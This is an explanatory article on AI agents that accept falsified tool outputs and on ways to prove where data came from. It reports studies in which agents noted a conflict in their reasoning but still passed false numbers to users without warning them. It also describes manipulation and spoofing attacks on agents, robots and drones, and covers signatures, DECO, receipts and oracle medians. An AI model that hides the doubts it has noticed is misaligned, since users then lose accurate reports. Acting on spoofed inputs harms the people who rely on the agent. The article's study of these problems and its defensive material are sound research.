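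When agents in the study answered multiple-choice questions about long texts from a sub-agent's report, a false report overrode 91.9% of the answers they supposedly knew. But without a report the models scored only about 40%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. The 91.9% figure deserves less weight because some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses, and an agent loses nothing by dropping a guess when it receives a report.

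### Right answers that stayed in the reasoning

Agents that adopted a falsehood rarely warned the user. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of their final answers included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the share was 1.5% without that model.

The agents showed signs of noticing a problem even when they didn't warn the user. Nearly every model made more calls to the code executor when it returned false numbers than when it returned true ones. The researchers could also read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, the text they produce before answering. When these models reported the executor's wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of runs for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger, and contained the correct number in 73.0% and 64.2%, respectively. None of the smaller model's 355 final answers warned the user, and only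 12 of the larger model's 173 did.

If the agent in the medicine store behaved like this, it might reason that 12 °C can't be right while the compressor is running normally, but still tell the pharmacist that the refrigerator is at 12 °C. The pharmacist would learn of the agent's doubt only by reading its reasoning.

The percentages overstate how often models detected the error, because a "conflict" could be a remark about rounding or formatting, and a model can mention the correct number without concluding that it's correct. The pattern may also differ between developers. OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and the summaries for the two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4–14% of the code executor runs. It's unclear whether those models detected fewer problems or the summaries left them out.

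### Prompts, labels and further training

Yang and colleagues then tested whether three added instructions would make agents built on six models more sceptical. They also measured accuracy when the tools returned correct results, because an agent could avoid adopting false results by rejecting everything.

| Instruction | Correct answers with honest search | Adoption with false search results | Adoption with false code output |
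|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare the output with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting output with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Disclose conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false search results the most, but it also made agents doubt accurate ones. Per hundred searches, agents gave 3.3 fewer correct answers when the results were accurate and adopted 7.8 fewer false answers when the results were false. If every wrong answer does equal harm, the instruction reduces harm only when more than about 30% of searches return false results (3.3 divided by the sum of 3.3 and 7.8). The real threshold is probably higher, because an agent that rejects one wrong answer may give another, and few operators would keep using a search tool that was wrong even 30% of the time.

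The instruction to verify barely reduced accuracy when tools returned correct information, so it's the better default. It had little effect on search, perhaps because the extra searches returned the same false information.

Labels on the search results helped a little. When the researchers told agents to consider a reliability label, agents adopted 70.3% of the false results marked "Low" and 74.9% of those marked "High". Source labels made even less difference. Agents adopted 72.4% of results labelled as coming from Wikipedia and 71.1% of those labelled as from the social network X.

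Further training on three models worked no better. Training on examples of agents that resisted false results made the models less accurate when given true ones, and didn't reliably reduce how often they adopted false ones. Training the models to prefer answers that rejected false results reduced adoption in all three, but by 4.7 percentage points at most. Rewarding correct answers increased adoption in two of them. A developer with far more data and computing power might do better, so these experiments don't show that training can't solve the problem.

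The models may already contain some of the information they need to detect false output. A simple classifier could distinguish true code output from false almost perfectly using three models' internal activity after a tool call. Shifting that activity in the direction associated with false output generally made the models adopt false output less often, but only one model clearly became more accurate. At the strongest setting, all three became less accurate even when the output was true.

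### Checking is different from recovering

Advice to verify assumes that checking again will reveal something new. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests this assumption with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which the tool misreports a table but the table itself stays correct. In one example, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, which the table lists at $450,000, but a program between the agent and its tool changes the reply to Store A. The amount is still right and no error message appears, but the agent can find the correct store by inspecting the original rows.

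The experiment tested a GPT model on 118 such tasks in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the tools returned correct data, the agents succeeded on 92–99% of the tasks. When a tool returned false data, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, to 59–67%. The tables typically had only three to twelve rows, so checking them would have taken little effort.

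ToxicBench measures checking and recovery separately. An agent has checked if, after receiving the false output, it makes a new, relevant tool call that returns evidence. It has recovered if it checked or pointed out the problem, and then gave the correct final answer. Suppose the medicine store's agent reads 4 °C from a probe with an ice pack against it, then reads the same probe again. It has checked but still believes the wrong temperature. An operator who counted only checks would think the agent was careful.

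Whether the agent recovered after checking depended largely on what the tool returned the second time. In the main comparison, the tool misreported only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks in a single attempt. When the researchers ran each task twice and kept the second answer, success reached 100%, because the second run could read accurate output. When they gave the second run the first answer and told it to verify that answer against the data, the automatic scorer recorded 90% success.

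The gap between rerunning and verifying may come from how the answers were scored. Human reviewers checked 20 of the tasks and judged all of the verifying agent's answers correct, while the automatic scorer had accepted only 80% of them. By the reviewers' judgments, a second attempt still raised success from 80% to 100%.

In a smaller experiment, Tao and Yin controlled the evidence that agents received. They gave agents a false first result on 24 tasks, then had them either start again or review their work, running each method twice per task. When the second round of evidence was accurate, starting again succeeded in all 48 runs and reviewing in 47. When it was false, each method failed in all 48 runs.

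They also let the tool misreport repeatedly, with a probability between 25% and 100% each time. In 1,572 runs, 101 agents checked and still gave the false answer. For 78 of them, every relevant check had returned false output. The other 23 had received at least one true output, but the scorer could identify the correct answer in that output in only one case. These agents mostly failed because they lacked good evidence, and there is little sign that they ignored evidence they had. The second tool in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' experiments could supply the independent evidence that was missing here.

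### Financial advice based on manipulated risk scores

A user talking to an AI financial adviser may rely on false data for many turns. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed advisory conversations with ten users, each with 23 decisions. At every step the agent looked up market data and news, then recommended three to five of ten stocks. The researchers ran each conversation twice, once with unaltered tools and once with tools manipulated to change the stocks' risk scores and slant the headlines.

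A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models. When given manipulated data, the models recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the user in 65–99% of turns. No agent openly questioned the data in any of 1,840 turns. When agents cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated number 80% of the time.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of the manipulation. Agents also failed often when their tools were not manipulated, because they had only ten stocks to choose from and one unsuitable stock was enough to fail a turn. But the manipulation did make the advice worse. In the first version, all seven models did worse under manipulation on a measure that accounts for how unsuitable the stocks were.

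The usual quality score did not reveal this because it measures how closely an agent's ranking of stocks matches an expert's and does not account for whether the stocks suit the user's risk tolerance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it barely moved, from 0.744 with honest tools to 0.723 with manipulated ones. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty for unsuitable stocks, the score fell by 26–49% across the seven models.

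Asking the agents to check themselves failed because they used the same manipulated data for the check. In another test, a frontier model compared the tool's data with its own knowledge and flagged the tampering in 99–100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. The agent had the evidence that most of the agents in ToxicBench lacked, and didn't act on it.

A monitor outside the agent compared the tool's risk scores with the true ones and caught the full manipulation every time. It missed one-point changes on the five-point scale, which still left unsuitable stocks in 93.9% of turns, and it couldn't detect slanted headlines. Such a monitor also needs a trustworthy copy of the scores, which an operator could give directly to the agent instead.

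### Robots, cars and drones with false sensor data

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. According to the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026), such a model receives a spoofed camera, positioning or range signal as an ordinary observation. The signal can add an object that isn't there or hide a hazard, and the model then plans its movements based on the false signal.

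A robot's camera is easy to fool. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested two open models, OpenVLA and π0, on four groups of simulated tasks. One attack placed a specially designed patch in the camera's view. OpenVLA then completed 0–7% of its tasks, depending on the group, and π0 completed 8–40%. Patches designed on one group of tasks also worked on the others. Another attack added a second robot arm to the scene, which left OpenVLA at 1–7% and π0 at 25–61%. The proposed defence compares the camera image with the robot's reading of its own joint positions, which a second arm in the image can't change.

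Attackers can also interfere with the sensor itself. *Phantom Menace* (2025) simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using means such as lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound, and confirmed them on real robots. How badly a robot failed depended on its task and the design of its model.

Drones are vulnerable to false satellite positioning. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), an attacker with free control of the navigation system's inputs reversed a drone's course and made it collide. *ARMOR* (2025) reports a similar crash with an ordinary controller trained by trial and error. A version built to withstand attacks never crashed and completed an average of 88% of its missions across five types of attack. That is a much larger improvement than prompts or training achieved for web search, but flying a set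 route is a far narrower task than answering questions.

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser pulses. Earlier research had already compromised them by spoofing, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, fed false scans to a simulated wheeled robot. Software turned the 360 distance readings into a short description of eight directions, which a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used to choose the next move. Three kinds of false scan each produced the attacker's chosen move in 30 out of 30 runs. One scan showed the way ahead as clear and the other seven directions as blocked, and the robot stopped although it could have driven forward.

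The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model ran at its most repeatable setting and the 30 runs were close to copies of one another. The robot also had no other sensor to consult, and stopping is a sensible reaction to being surrounded. The attacker sent the scans over the robot's unprotected internal network, and anyone with that access could have driven the motors directly. Dorzhiev argues that a false scan is harder to notice than direct control of the motors, because the logs show a robot that responded properly to obstacles.

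A false belief about the physical world doesn't always lead to the action an attacker wants. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker changes the written description of a scene that a language model uses to plan a robot's actions, for instance by misstating where an object is. The tests covered three models in three simulators and counted only tasks the robot could complete with a true description. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 99% of the plans followed the attacker's goal, but the robot achieved that goal in only 46% of cases. The rest failed because of poor plans, objects out of reach or actions the simulator didn't allow. GPT-5.6-luna adopted the false goal less often, in 79% of plans, but the robot also achieved it in 46% of cases.

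The researchers also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot, which left its route halfway and walked towards a computer. They wrote the scene description by hand, without using a sensor. The trial shows that false text can redirect a real robot, but not how easily an attacker could produce that text by fooling a camera.

Sensor data can also degrade without an attacker. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran the driving model Alpamayo R1 through 1,996 scenarios with added noise, extreme lighting and fog. They found that the consistency of the model's stated reasoning was a good indicator of whether its planned path was reliable. Inconsistent reasoning could therefore be a useful warning, though a well-made false input might leave the reasoning consistent.

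### Stronger models

Most of the language models in these experiments were small or mid-sized, and developers have since replaced many of them. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller search test on four stronger models, using 90 questions. GPT-5.4 adopted 52.0% of the plausible falsehoods it received, Claude Sonnet 5 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 49.2% and Grok 4.6 48.9%. Their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%, well below the original 14 models' average of 56.4%. The samples were small, so Claude Sonnet 5's true override rate could plausibly be from 14% to 55%.

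The two Claude models also received false results less often, on 60% and 72% of the questions, presumably because they searched less. Each gave the false answer on about 36% of all 90 questions.

These four models have newer successors too, and the experiments here don't cover the strongest models available in December 2026, whose results are hard to predict. GPT-5.4 did better than its smaller versions, which had adoption rates of 72.0% and 83.4% on the full set of questions. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, a lighter model, had a lower adoption rate on the full set than any of the four stronger models had on the set they were given. In Wu and colleagues' financial test, more capable models tended to do worse. The smallest model recommended unsuitable stocks in 64.8% of turns and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92.6%, perhaps because a more capable agent follows its tools more faithfully.

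### Comparison with a contract

A smart contract accepts every false input that its programmer's limits don't block, which is an adoption rate of 100% if there are no limits. Nearly every agent here had a lower rate. But the programmer knows in advance that the contract will accept the data from its feed and can plan for that, while an agent's resistance depends on details that an operator may not think to test.

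In ToxicBench, GPT-5.4-mini's success depended on both the agent framework and the kind of false data its tool returned. When the tool returned false numbers, the model succeeded on 32% of tasks in the LangGraph framework and 62% in smolagents. When the tool misreported labels and meanings instead, it succeeded on 79% in LangGraph and 46% in smolagents. An operator who had tested only with false numbers would have picked the worse framework for false labels.

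Partial resistance is also weak protection against someone who can try repeatedly. If an agent accepts half the falsehoods it receives, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with five attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. For the medicine store, one success could destroy a sound batch of insulin.

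## Proving where data came from

Agents often fail to notice that a claim is false. It is easier to check whether the claim came from the source it names, because software can do this by arithmetic without judging the content. Oracle developers have built several methods for this, and some agent developers are now copying them. Each method produces an attestation, a checkable statement of where data came from or what program produced it.

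### What a signature shows

Most attestations depend on digital signatures, which a signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the public one. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, works even with numbers small enough to check on a calculator. Suppose a thermometer in the medicine store publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a reading of 4 °C, it raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

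*4⁷ mod 33 = 16*

It sends the reading, 4, together with the signature, 16. Anyone can raise the signature to the published power and recover the reading:

*16³ mod 33 = 4*

If someone on the building's network changes the reading to 5, the check still gives 4, and the store's software rejects the message. A valid signature for 5 would be 14, but computing it requires the secret 7. An attacker could find that secret when the number is as small as 33, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the secret follows from those factors. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and real systems sign a hash of the data so the message can be any length.

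The check shows that somebody or something with the secret key signed exactly these data. Before relying on the reading, the store must also assume that nobody has copied the key and that the published numbers belong to that thermometer. The reading must also be fresh, because a message that an attacker recorded last night still has a valid signature this morning. The thermometer should therefore include the time in what it signs.

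### Why a secure web connection leaves no evidence

Most web pages travel over TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. TLS protects visitors well, but it doesn't let an agent that reads a recall notice on a manufacturer's website prove what it read.

When the agent connects, the website presents a certificate for its public key and signs its part of a key exchange. The two sides then derive shared secret session keys. From then on, the website attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each piece of the page instead of signing it. A MAC is a short tag computed from the content and a shared key, and it takes far less computation than a signature.

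The tag convinces the agent because only the agent and the website have the key, and the agent knows it didn't compute the tag itself. The pharmacist can't rule out that the agent did. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that the visitor holds the same key as the website and can therefore forge any part of the session. A full recording of the connection, with all its keys, is no better evidence than a screenshot. The website signs only the key exchange, so its signature shows that a connection took place but not what the page contained.

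A reporter who tells a smart contract that an exchange's website shows a price of 3 has the same difficulty. Engineers have tried four remedies:

| Remedy | What a valid proof establishes | What the recipient must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware fetches the page and signs it | A particular program received this text from this website | The chip, the program, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
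| The visitor and a second party split the session key | The website sent this text during a session in which the second party took part | The second party's refusal to help the visitor forge |
| The source signs its own data | Someone with the source's key issued this statement | The source's care with its key |
| A camera or sensor signs at capture | A device with this key produced this file | The device's maker and software, and whoever controls what is in front of it |

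The recipient must also trust the source to be right, whichever remedy it uses.

### Secure hardware

Town Crier, an oracle first deployed on Ethereum, used SGX, a feature of some Intel processors. SGX runs a program in a sealed area called an enclave. If the hardware works as intended, even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The oracle works in four steps:

1. The program in the enclave creates a signing key and never lets the secret half out. The processor attests that this exact program is running and that the public half belongs to it.
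2. A contract asks for a price. The program opens the TLS connection itself, so the session keys exist only inside the enclave and the operator can't forge the page.
3. The program picks out the price and signs it.
4. The operator passes the signed price to the blockchain, where the contract checks the signature.

On their website, Town Crier's developers promise that users don't have to trust any service provider and "need only believe that SGX is properly implemented." By 2019, Zhang and colleagues cited attacks on SGX as a reason to do without it. They noted that a smart contract can hedge against a false answer by querying several SGX machines, but a single compromised machine is enough to leak a user's password.

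In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published two further attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. Both require physical access to a server and cheap equipment that observes the traffic between processor and memory. They recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestations, and anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave.

Intel says these features were never meant to withstand this kind of physical attack. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring for users of an oracle, because the operator they are trying not to rely on may have physical access to the machine. The same problem arises when an AI company runs its own hardware and offers attestations from it to prove which model or tool produced an answer.

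### Splitting the session key

The visitor can forge a TLS session because they have the whole key. TLSNotary therefore had a second party hold part of the key until the visitor handed over a copy of the session. The early oracle service Oraclize used TLSNotary's proofs. At the time of the *DECO* paper, TLSNotary worked only with outdated versions of TLS, though its developers have since rebuilt it. DECO applied the idea to modern TLS without requiring any changes to the website.

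In an ordinary connection, both sides start with the same public point *G* on an elliptic curve. The website picks a secret number *s* and sends *s·G*, and the visitor picks a secret number *c* and sends *c·G*. Each side multiplies what it received by its own secret, so both get *s·c·G*. An eavesdropper who sees only the two messages can't feasibly compute that value.

DECO makes the visitor's secret the sum of two numbers. The prover, who wants to prove something about a page, picks *p*, and the verifier, who wants to be convinced, picks *v*. The verifier sends the prover *v·G*, the prover adds *p·G*, and the website receives the total as if it came from a single visitor. It multiplies by *s* as usual:

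*s · (p·G + v·G) = p · (s·G) + v · (s·G)*

The prover can compute only the first term on the right, and the verifier only the second. They then derive the session keys from these two terms using two-party computation, which lets each contribute a secret without showing it to the other. In one common configuration of TLS, the prover gets the full encryption key and half of the MAC key. The verifier gets the other half of the MAC key and can't read the page.

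The order of the next steps prevents forgery. The two parties jointly compute the tag for the request, and the prover sends the request. When the page arrives, the prover gives the verifier an encrypted copy while neither of them can make a valid tag alone. The verifier releases its half of the key only after it has this copy. The prover could then forge tags, but it can't change the copy the verifier already has.

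Finally, the prover reveals part of the page or proves a statement about it with a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that a statement is true, for instance that a bank balance exceeds $1,000, without revealing the data behind it. In the 2019 tests over a long-distance network, setting up the keys took 2.85 seconds, the request took 2.52 seconds and the proofs took 3 to 13 seconds. An agent could wait that long before destroying a batch of insulin, but probably not for every page it reads during a search.

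If the prover and verifier collude, they have the whole key and can forge any page. A DECO proof therefore convinces the verifier, but it convinces other people only as far as they trust the verifier. A smart contract can't take part in the key exchange, so Zhang and colleagues expect oracle operators to act as verifiers for it, and suggest that contracts query several of them. Users still have to trust someone, but with less than before.

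Proof that text came from a website is also weaker than proof that the website's owner wrote it. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer, Bob, who wants to appear richer than he is. He sends customer service a message containing the text "balance: $5000", opens his sent messages, and reveals only that fragment, which did come from the bank's server. DECO counters this by making the prover show where the fragment sits in the page's structure, which works when the page has a predictable format.

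Agents often face this problem, since shops display customer reviews and manufacturers run discussion forums. Suppose a stranger falsely comments on a manufacturer's site that a batch is contaminated. A proof that the comment came from that site would be correct, but it would make the agent more likely to believe the comment.

The paper openly assumes that the website is right. It states, "We assume an honest server", and its formal definition counts whatever the server answers as the "ground truth". The assumption is legitimate in a paper about proving origin, but it leaves the oracle problem out of the definition.

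### Sources and devices that sign

This machinery would be unnecessary if sources signed what they published. A manufacturer could sign each recall notice, and an agent could check a copy from any website without a second party or special hardware. The check would fail if anyone had changed a batch number along the way.

Zhang and colleagues object that every website would have to change its software, and that a source could refuse to sign data it didn't want people to take elsewhere. The second objection matters for someone like Bob, whose bank may not want to help him export his records. It hardly applies to recall notices, because the manufacturer wants them shared. The cost of changing the software is the more serious obstacle there. A signed notice also needs an expiry date or a way to look up its status, because the signature remains valid after the manufacturer withdraws the notice.

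When a source signs its data, users no longer have to trust the messenger, but the signature doesn't make the data any more accurate, as Coinbase's signed price for DAI showed.

Cameras and other sensors can sign data as they capture it, which gives people less opportunity to tamper with it than if an office computer signs it later. But a device can also sign data it didn't capture. In 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where pictures come from. A photographer then found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture that contained an image from elsewhere, so an AI-generated scene could receive valid credentials. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

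Nikon could correct that fault in software, but it can't stop somebody from photographing a screen. The camera then correctly certifies that this light reached its sensor. Some makers also record depth information to detect flat subjects, which makes the trick harder but doesn't change what the signature covers. Similarly, a thermometer that signs its readings has no fault to correct when somebody puts an ice pack against it or warms it to win a bet on the weather.

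### Forged reports that passed the check

Real trades produced the misleading prices in the Mango Markets and Nostra thefts. In three other cases, from the second half of 2026, attackers stole about $35 million in total after contracts accepted reports of prices that no market had produced. Proofs of origin are meant to stop this second kind of attack.

Ostium, a trading platform on the Arbitrum blockchain, lost $23.75 million in July. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) describes how the attacker compromised the systems outside the blockchain that supplied prices, and disguised false price reports as valid ones. The attacker then opened and closed large positions in quick succession. An attacker who can make a platform quote an asset at $100 and a moment later at $110 can buy at the first price and sell at the second. The profit came from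 the vault that Ostium's backers fund to cover the other side of each trade. Traders' collateral was in separate contracts and was not directly affected.

The same month, Bonzo Lend, a lending platform, lost about $9 million because of a flaw in its verifier, the code that decides whether a price report is genuine. A strong signature scheme doesn't guarantee that this code is correct. If the verifier accepts even one kind of invalid report, an attacker can exploit that flaw without breaking the signature scheme.

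The third victim was Hydration, a DeFi blockchain connected to the Polkadot network. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that an attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a system that carries messages between blockchains. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars and lent against it. It paused its network and offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest.

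These cases support using signatures, but not relying on them alone. A reliable check of origin would have kept the false prices out. But each platform had such a check, and once a report passed it, the contracts treated the price as correct. Hydration's contracts evidently had no effective limit on how much value they could assign to a small deposit.

### The BN254 warning

The mathematics behind a proof can fail too. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many projects use for zero-knowledge proofs, "should now be treated as insecure". According to White, the researchers did not explain the weakness or say what an attack would cost. Justin Drake, who posted separately, thought there was a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, with one forged proof costing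 far less than the sum the service holds.

Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, and two other privacy tools that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, together held about $96 million. Nobody can repair Tornado Cash because its contracts can't be changed, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks. It said Ethereum and ordinary wallets are not affected.

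The curve's estimated security had been falling for years. In an earlier audit, Zellic's *BN254 security level* noted that better algorithms had reduced it from 128 bits to around 102. Each bit doubles the work an attack requires, so losing 26 bits made an attack about 67 million times easier, though still impractical. The cryptocurrency Zcash had switched to another curve for this reason.

An agent's operator should be able to replace the verifier. That is simple for the medicine store, which runs ordinary software, but impossible for a contract whose code nobody can change. Old attestations are a harder problem, because once attackers can forge a type of proof, a genuine one from last year looks the same as a fake made this morning. A ledger can help with this, although it couldn't help with Pat's degree. If the store recorded a proof's hash on the ledger before forgery became feasible,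 the record shows that the proof already existed then.

### Receipts for tool calls

An agent usually answers its user in prose, such as "I searched the recall database and found nothing on this batch." The user can't tell from this whether the agent searched, what the database returned, or whether the agent reported it correctly. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a lightweight way to check.

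In most agents, the language model writes a request to use a tool, and the program around it, called the runtime, runs the tool and passes the output back. Basu's runtime also writes a receipt for every call, listing the tool, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as names or prices. The runtime adds a message authentication code (MAC), computed with a key that the model never receives.

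The model then writes its answer and labels each claim as a direct tool result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. Basu takes these categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which studied valid sources of knowledge. Finally, a checker compares the claims with the receipts. Models attached the labels in 85–92% of cases. The checker treats an unlabelled answer as having no evidence.

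Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. In 1,200 of them, Basu inserted one of six kinds of error into a correct answer, using each kind equally often.

| Error in the agent's answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Says that nothing was found when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Changes a fact in the tool's output | 89.1% |
| Changes the number of results | 87.6% |
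| Presents an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Cites a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average only 87%. With equal numbers of each error, the two figures should match. It's odd that nearly 6% of invented tool calls went undetected, since a call without a receipt should be the easiest error to spot. The checker wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Basu acknowledges that artificial errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make unprompted.

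Checking added less than 15 milliseconds per answer, whereas zero-knowledge proofs for AI agents take minutes per query and need specialised hardware. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two methods prove different things. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular model computed a particular output, which protects a customer whose provider might secretly use a cheaper model, but it doesn't show whether the output is a hallucination. A receipt shows what a tool returned, provided the runtime is honest. Basu accepts that the methods could be combined.

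A receipt uses a MAC, so anyone who can check it can also forge it, as with a TLS session. The company that runs the agent can use receipts to catch its own model inventing a search, but an insurer who wants to know why the store destroyed $50,000 of insulin has no reason to accept them as proof. A public-key signature would solve this if someone other than the company held the secret key.

The published design also has a gap. The MAC covers the hashes, the tool's name and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts, which the checker compares with the answer. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count without invalidating the MAC. This is easy to fix by including those fields in the MAC or recomputing them from an output whose hash matches.

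### Valid receipts for false results

Basu found that 98.7% of claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct, and that most of the rest were wrong because the tool itself had returned an error. That is a good result for a benchmark in which tools rarely failed, but it would not hold in the tests where Yang and colleagues deliberately made tools return false results. An agent that repeated a false search result saying Olaf Scholz was chancellor would have had a valid receipt for the claim.

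Receipts could even discourage good judgment. Some of the agents in that study ignored a code executor's wrong number and calculated the right one themselves. A checker that compared answers with receipts would flag the correct number as an error. An operator who used receipts to train or reward agents would be teaching them to repeat their tools' output, even when it was wrong. It would be safer to treat a mismatch as a reason to check both the answer and the tool's output.

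It also matters where data is signed, and the best place is as close to the measurement as possible. In ToxicBench, the data-analysis test by Tao and Yin, a program between the agent and its tool changed "Store B" to "Store A". If the tool had signed its reply, the change would have made the signature invalid, but a runtime that wrote its receipt after the change would have certified "Store A".

### Logs that outsiders can't check

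Operators already keep records, called traces, of what their agents do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 71 works on these records, distinguishes traces that are only logged from those that reveal later tampering and those that come with an attestation. The descriptions of the systems it reviewed did not establish either of the stronger guarantees. As described, the operator could edit, shorten or reorder the log afterwards.

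That is fine for a programmer looking for a bug, who has no motive to deceive himself, but it is a poor basis for an audit or a lawsuit, where the log's keeper and its reader may be opponents. The finding covers only what developers have described, and Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from fifteen starting works, so other systems may do better. Basu's receipts, published three months earlier, show that a signed design is feasible.

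Attesting a full trace would create a privacy problem, because traces contain passwords, documents and personal data. Wang and colleagues suggest committing only to the trace's structure, meaning which steps took place and in what order. This would reveal a deleted step without disclosing its contents, but it might also withhold details that an investigator needs.

Even a perfect trace doesn't prove why an agent acted. It can record that the agent opened a recall notice and then destroyed a batch, but finding out whether the agent would have destroyed the batch anyway takes a rerun without the notice or some other test. An agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence, since a model can cite a page that had no influence on its answer. Wang and colleagues also warn that "attestation should not be read as evidence of correctness."

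### What signing would change in the medicine store

Suppose the store's owner installs thermometers that sign their readings, buys from manufacturers that sign their recall notices, and has an independent company sign a receipt for each tool call. If the agent reports a search of the recall database that it never ran, there will be no receipt. If an intruder on the network changes 12 °C to 4 °C, the signature check will fail. Both checks are useful, and the software can make them without relying on the language model.

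The software should also enforce the result of the signature check by blocking any reading that fails before the model sees it and raising an alarm. Adding "signature invalid" to the text of the reading may accomplish little, because Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false search results almost as readily when a label called them unreliable. Most web pages can't be checked this way because their publishers don't sign them, and an agent restricted to signed sources couldn't answer many of the questions for which it needs the web.

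If an employee at the manufacturer types the wrong batch number into a recall notice, every attestation will still be valid, as with Pat's degree, and the agent will destroy the wrong batch. In the theft from the DeFi platform KelpDAO, a valid attestation likewise described an event that hadn't happened. In the recall case, the attestations still help the owner afterwards, because they show that the wrong number came from the manufacturer and that neither the agent nor the network changed it. The owner therefore knows whom to ask for compensation.

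That gives a manufacturer with a reputation and money to lose a reason to be careful. It doesn't deter someone who registers a new website, signs a false notice and disappears, because the signature identifies only a key that nobody will use again. It also doesn't help when the source is honest but mistaken and the insulin is already gone. To find such an error in time, the store needs an observation independent of that source.

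## Combining many reporters

The simplest way to get an independent observation is to ask several reporters the same question and combine their answers. Oracle developers do this with decentralised networks, in which different operators each run a node that reports the price of the same asset. One node can then fail or report a false price without determining what the contract receives.

### From separate observations to one price

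Chainlink calls its procedure Offchain Reporting, because most of the work happens outside the blockchain. Chainlink's *Offchain Reporting*, a page of its documentation, outlines the procedure, and Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2025), in *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0*, specify its latest version. For a price feed, it works roughly like this:

1. Each node looks up the price, ideally from several data providers, and signs the number it found.
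2. The nodes send their signed observations to one another and agree on a list.
3. A quorum, meaning a required minimum number of nodes, signs a report that contains the observations.
4. One of the nodes sends the report to a contract on the blockchain.

The nodes pay for one transaction instead of one each. The contract then checks the report, can pay every node that contributed, and publishes the median (the middle value when the observations are sorted), according to a patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for providing secure information to a decentralized computing environment*.

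### What the median guarantees

Suppose the medicine store replaces its three thermometers with seven. Four of them work and read 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 °C. Somebody has tampered with the other three, which all read 30 °C. The mean is 15.2 °C, which might lead the agent to destroy the stock. The median is the fourth-lowest reading, 4.2 °C. It would still be 4.2 °C if the false readings were 3,000 °C, whereas a single false reading can move the mean as far as the attacker likes.

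This holds in general. If fewer than half of the reports are corrupted, the median lies between the lowest and the highest honest report. To see why, take an odd number of reports, *2m + 1*, of which at most *m* are corrupted. The median is in position *m + 1*, so at least *m + 1* reports are as high as the median or higher, counting the median itself. Only *m* reports can be corrupted, so at least one of these is honest, and the median can't exceed the highest honest report. The same argument from the other end shows that it can't fall below the lowest one:

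*lowest honest report ≤ median ≤ highest honest report*

With an even number of reports, the argument applies to each of the two middle values, and therefore to their average.

The protection ends once more than half of the readings are false. If the thermometer that read 4.2 °C also starts to read 30 °C, four of the seven readings are false and the median jumps to 30 °C.

Even below that limit, the median is guaranteed only to lie between the lowest and highest honest reports. Suppose the store has a warm shelf near the door, and the four honest thermometers correctly read 4, 5, 7 and 9 °C. Three false readings of 30 °C make the median 9 °C, above the store's maximum of 8 °C, while three of −20 °C make it 4 °C. An attacker with a minority of the thermometers can therefore still decide whether the agent raises an alarm. Price feeds have the same weakness when a market moves quickly, because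 honest nodes that check the price a few seconds apart will report quite different prices.

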